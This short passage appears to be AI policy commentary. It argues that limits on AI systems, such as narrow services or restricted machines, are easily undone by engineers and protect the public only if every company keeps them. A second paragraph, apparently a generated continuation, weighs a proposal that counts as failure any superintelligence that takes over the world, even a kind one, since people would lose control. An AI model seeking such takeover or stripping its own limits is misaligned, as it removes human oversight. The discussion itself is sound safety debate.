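Most of these limits are easier to remove than to design. An engineer can connect narrow services, run Scientist AI in a loop, rent more memory for a restricted machine, or give a model whose perplexity was approved another round of reinforcement learning. A company could choose not to do any of this, but the limit would protect the public only if every other company with a similar model did the same.

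Altman and Brockman's OpenAI proposal also changes what success would mean. A superintelligence that took over the world but spared everyone could pass Soares's 50% bar, but it would fail under this proposal, even if it governed kindly for a century, because people would no longer be in control.
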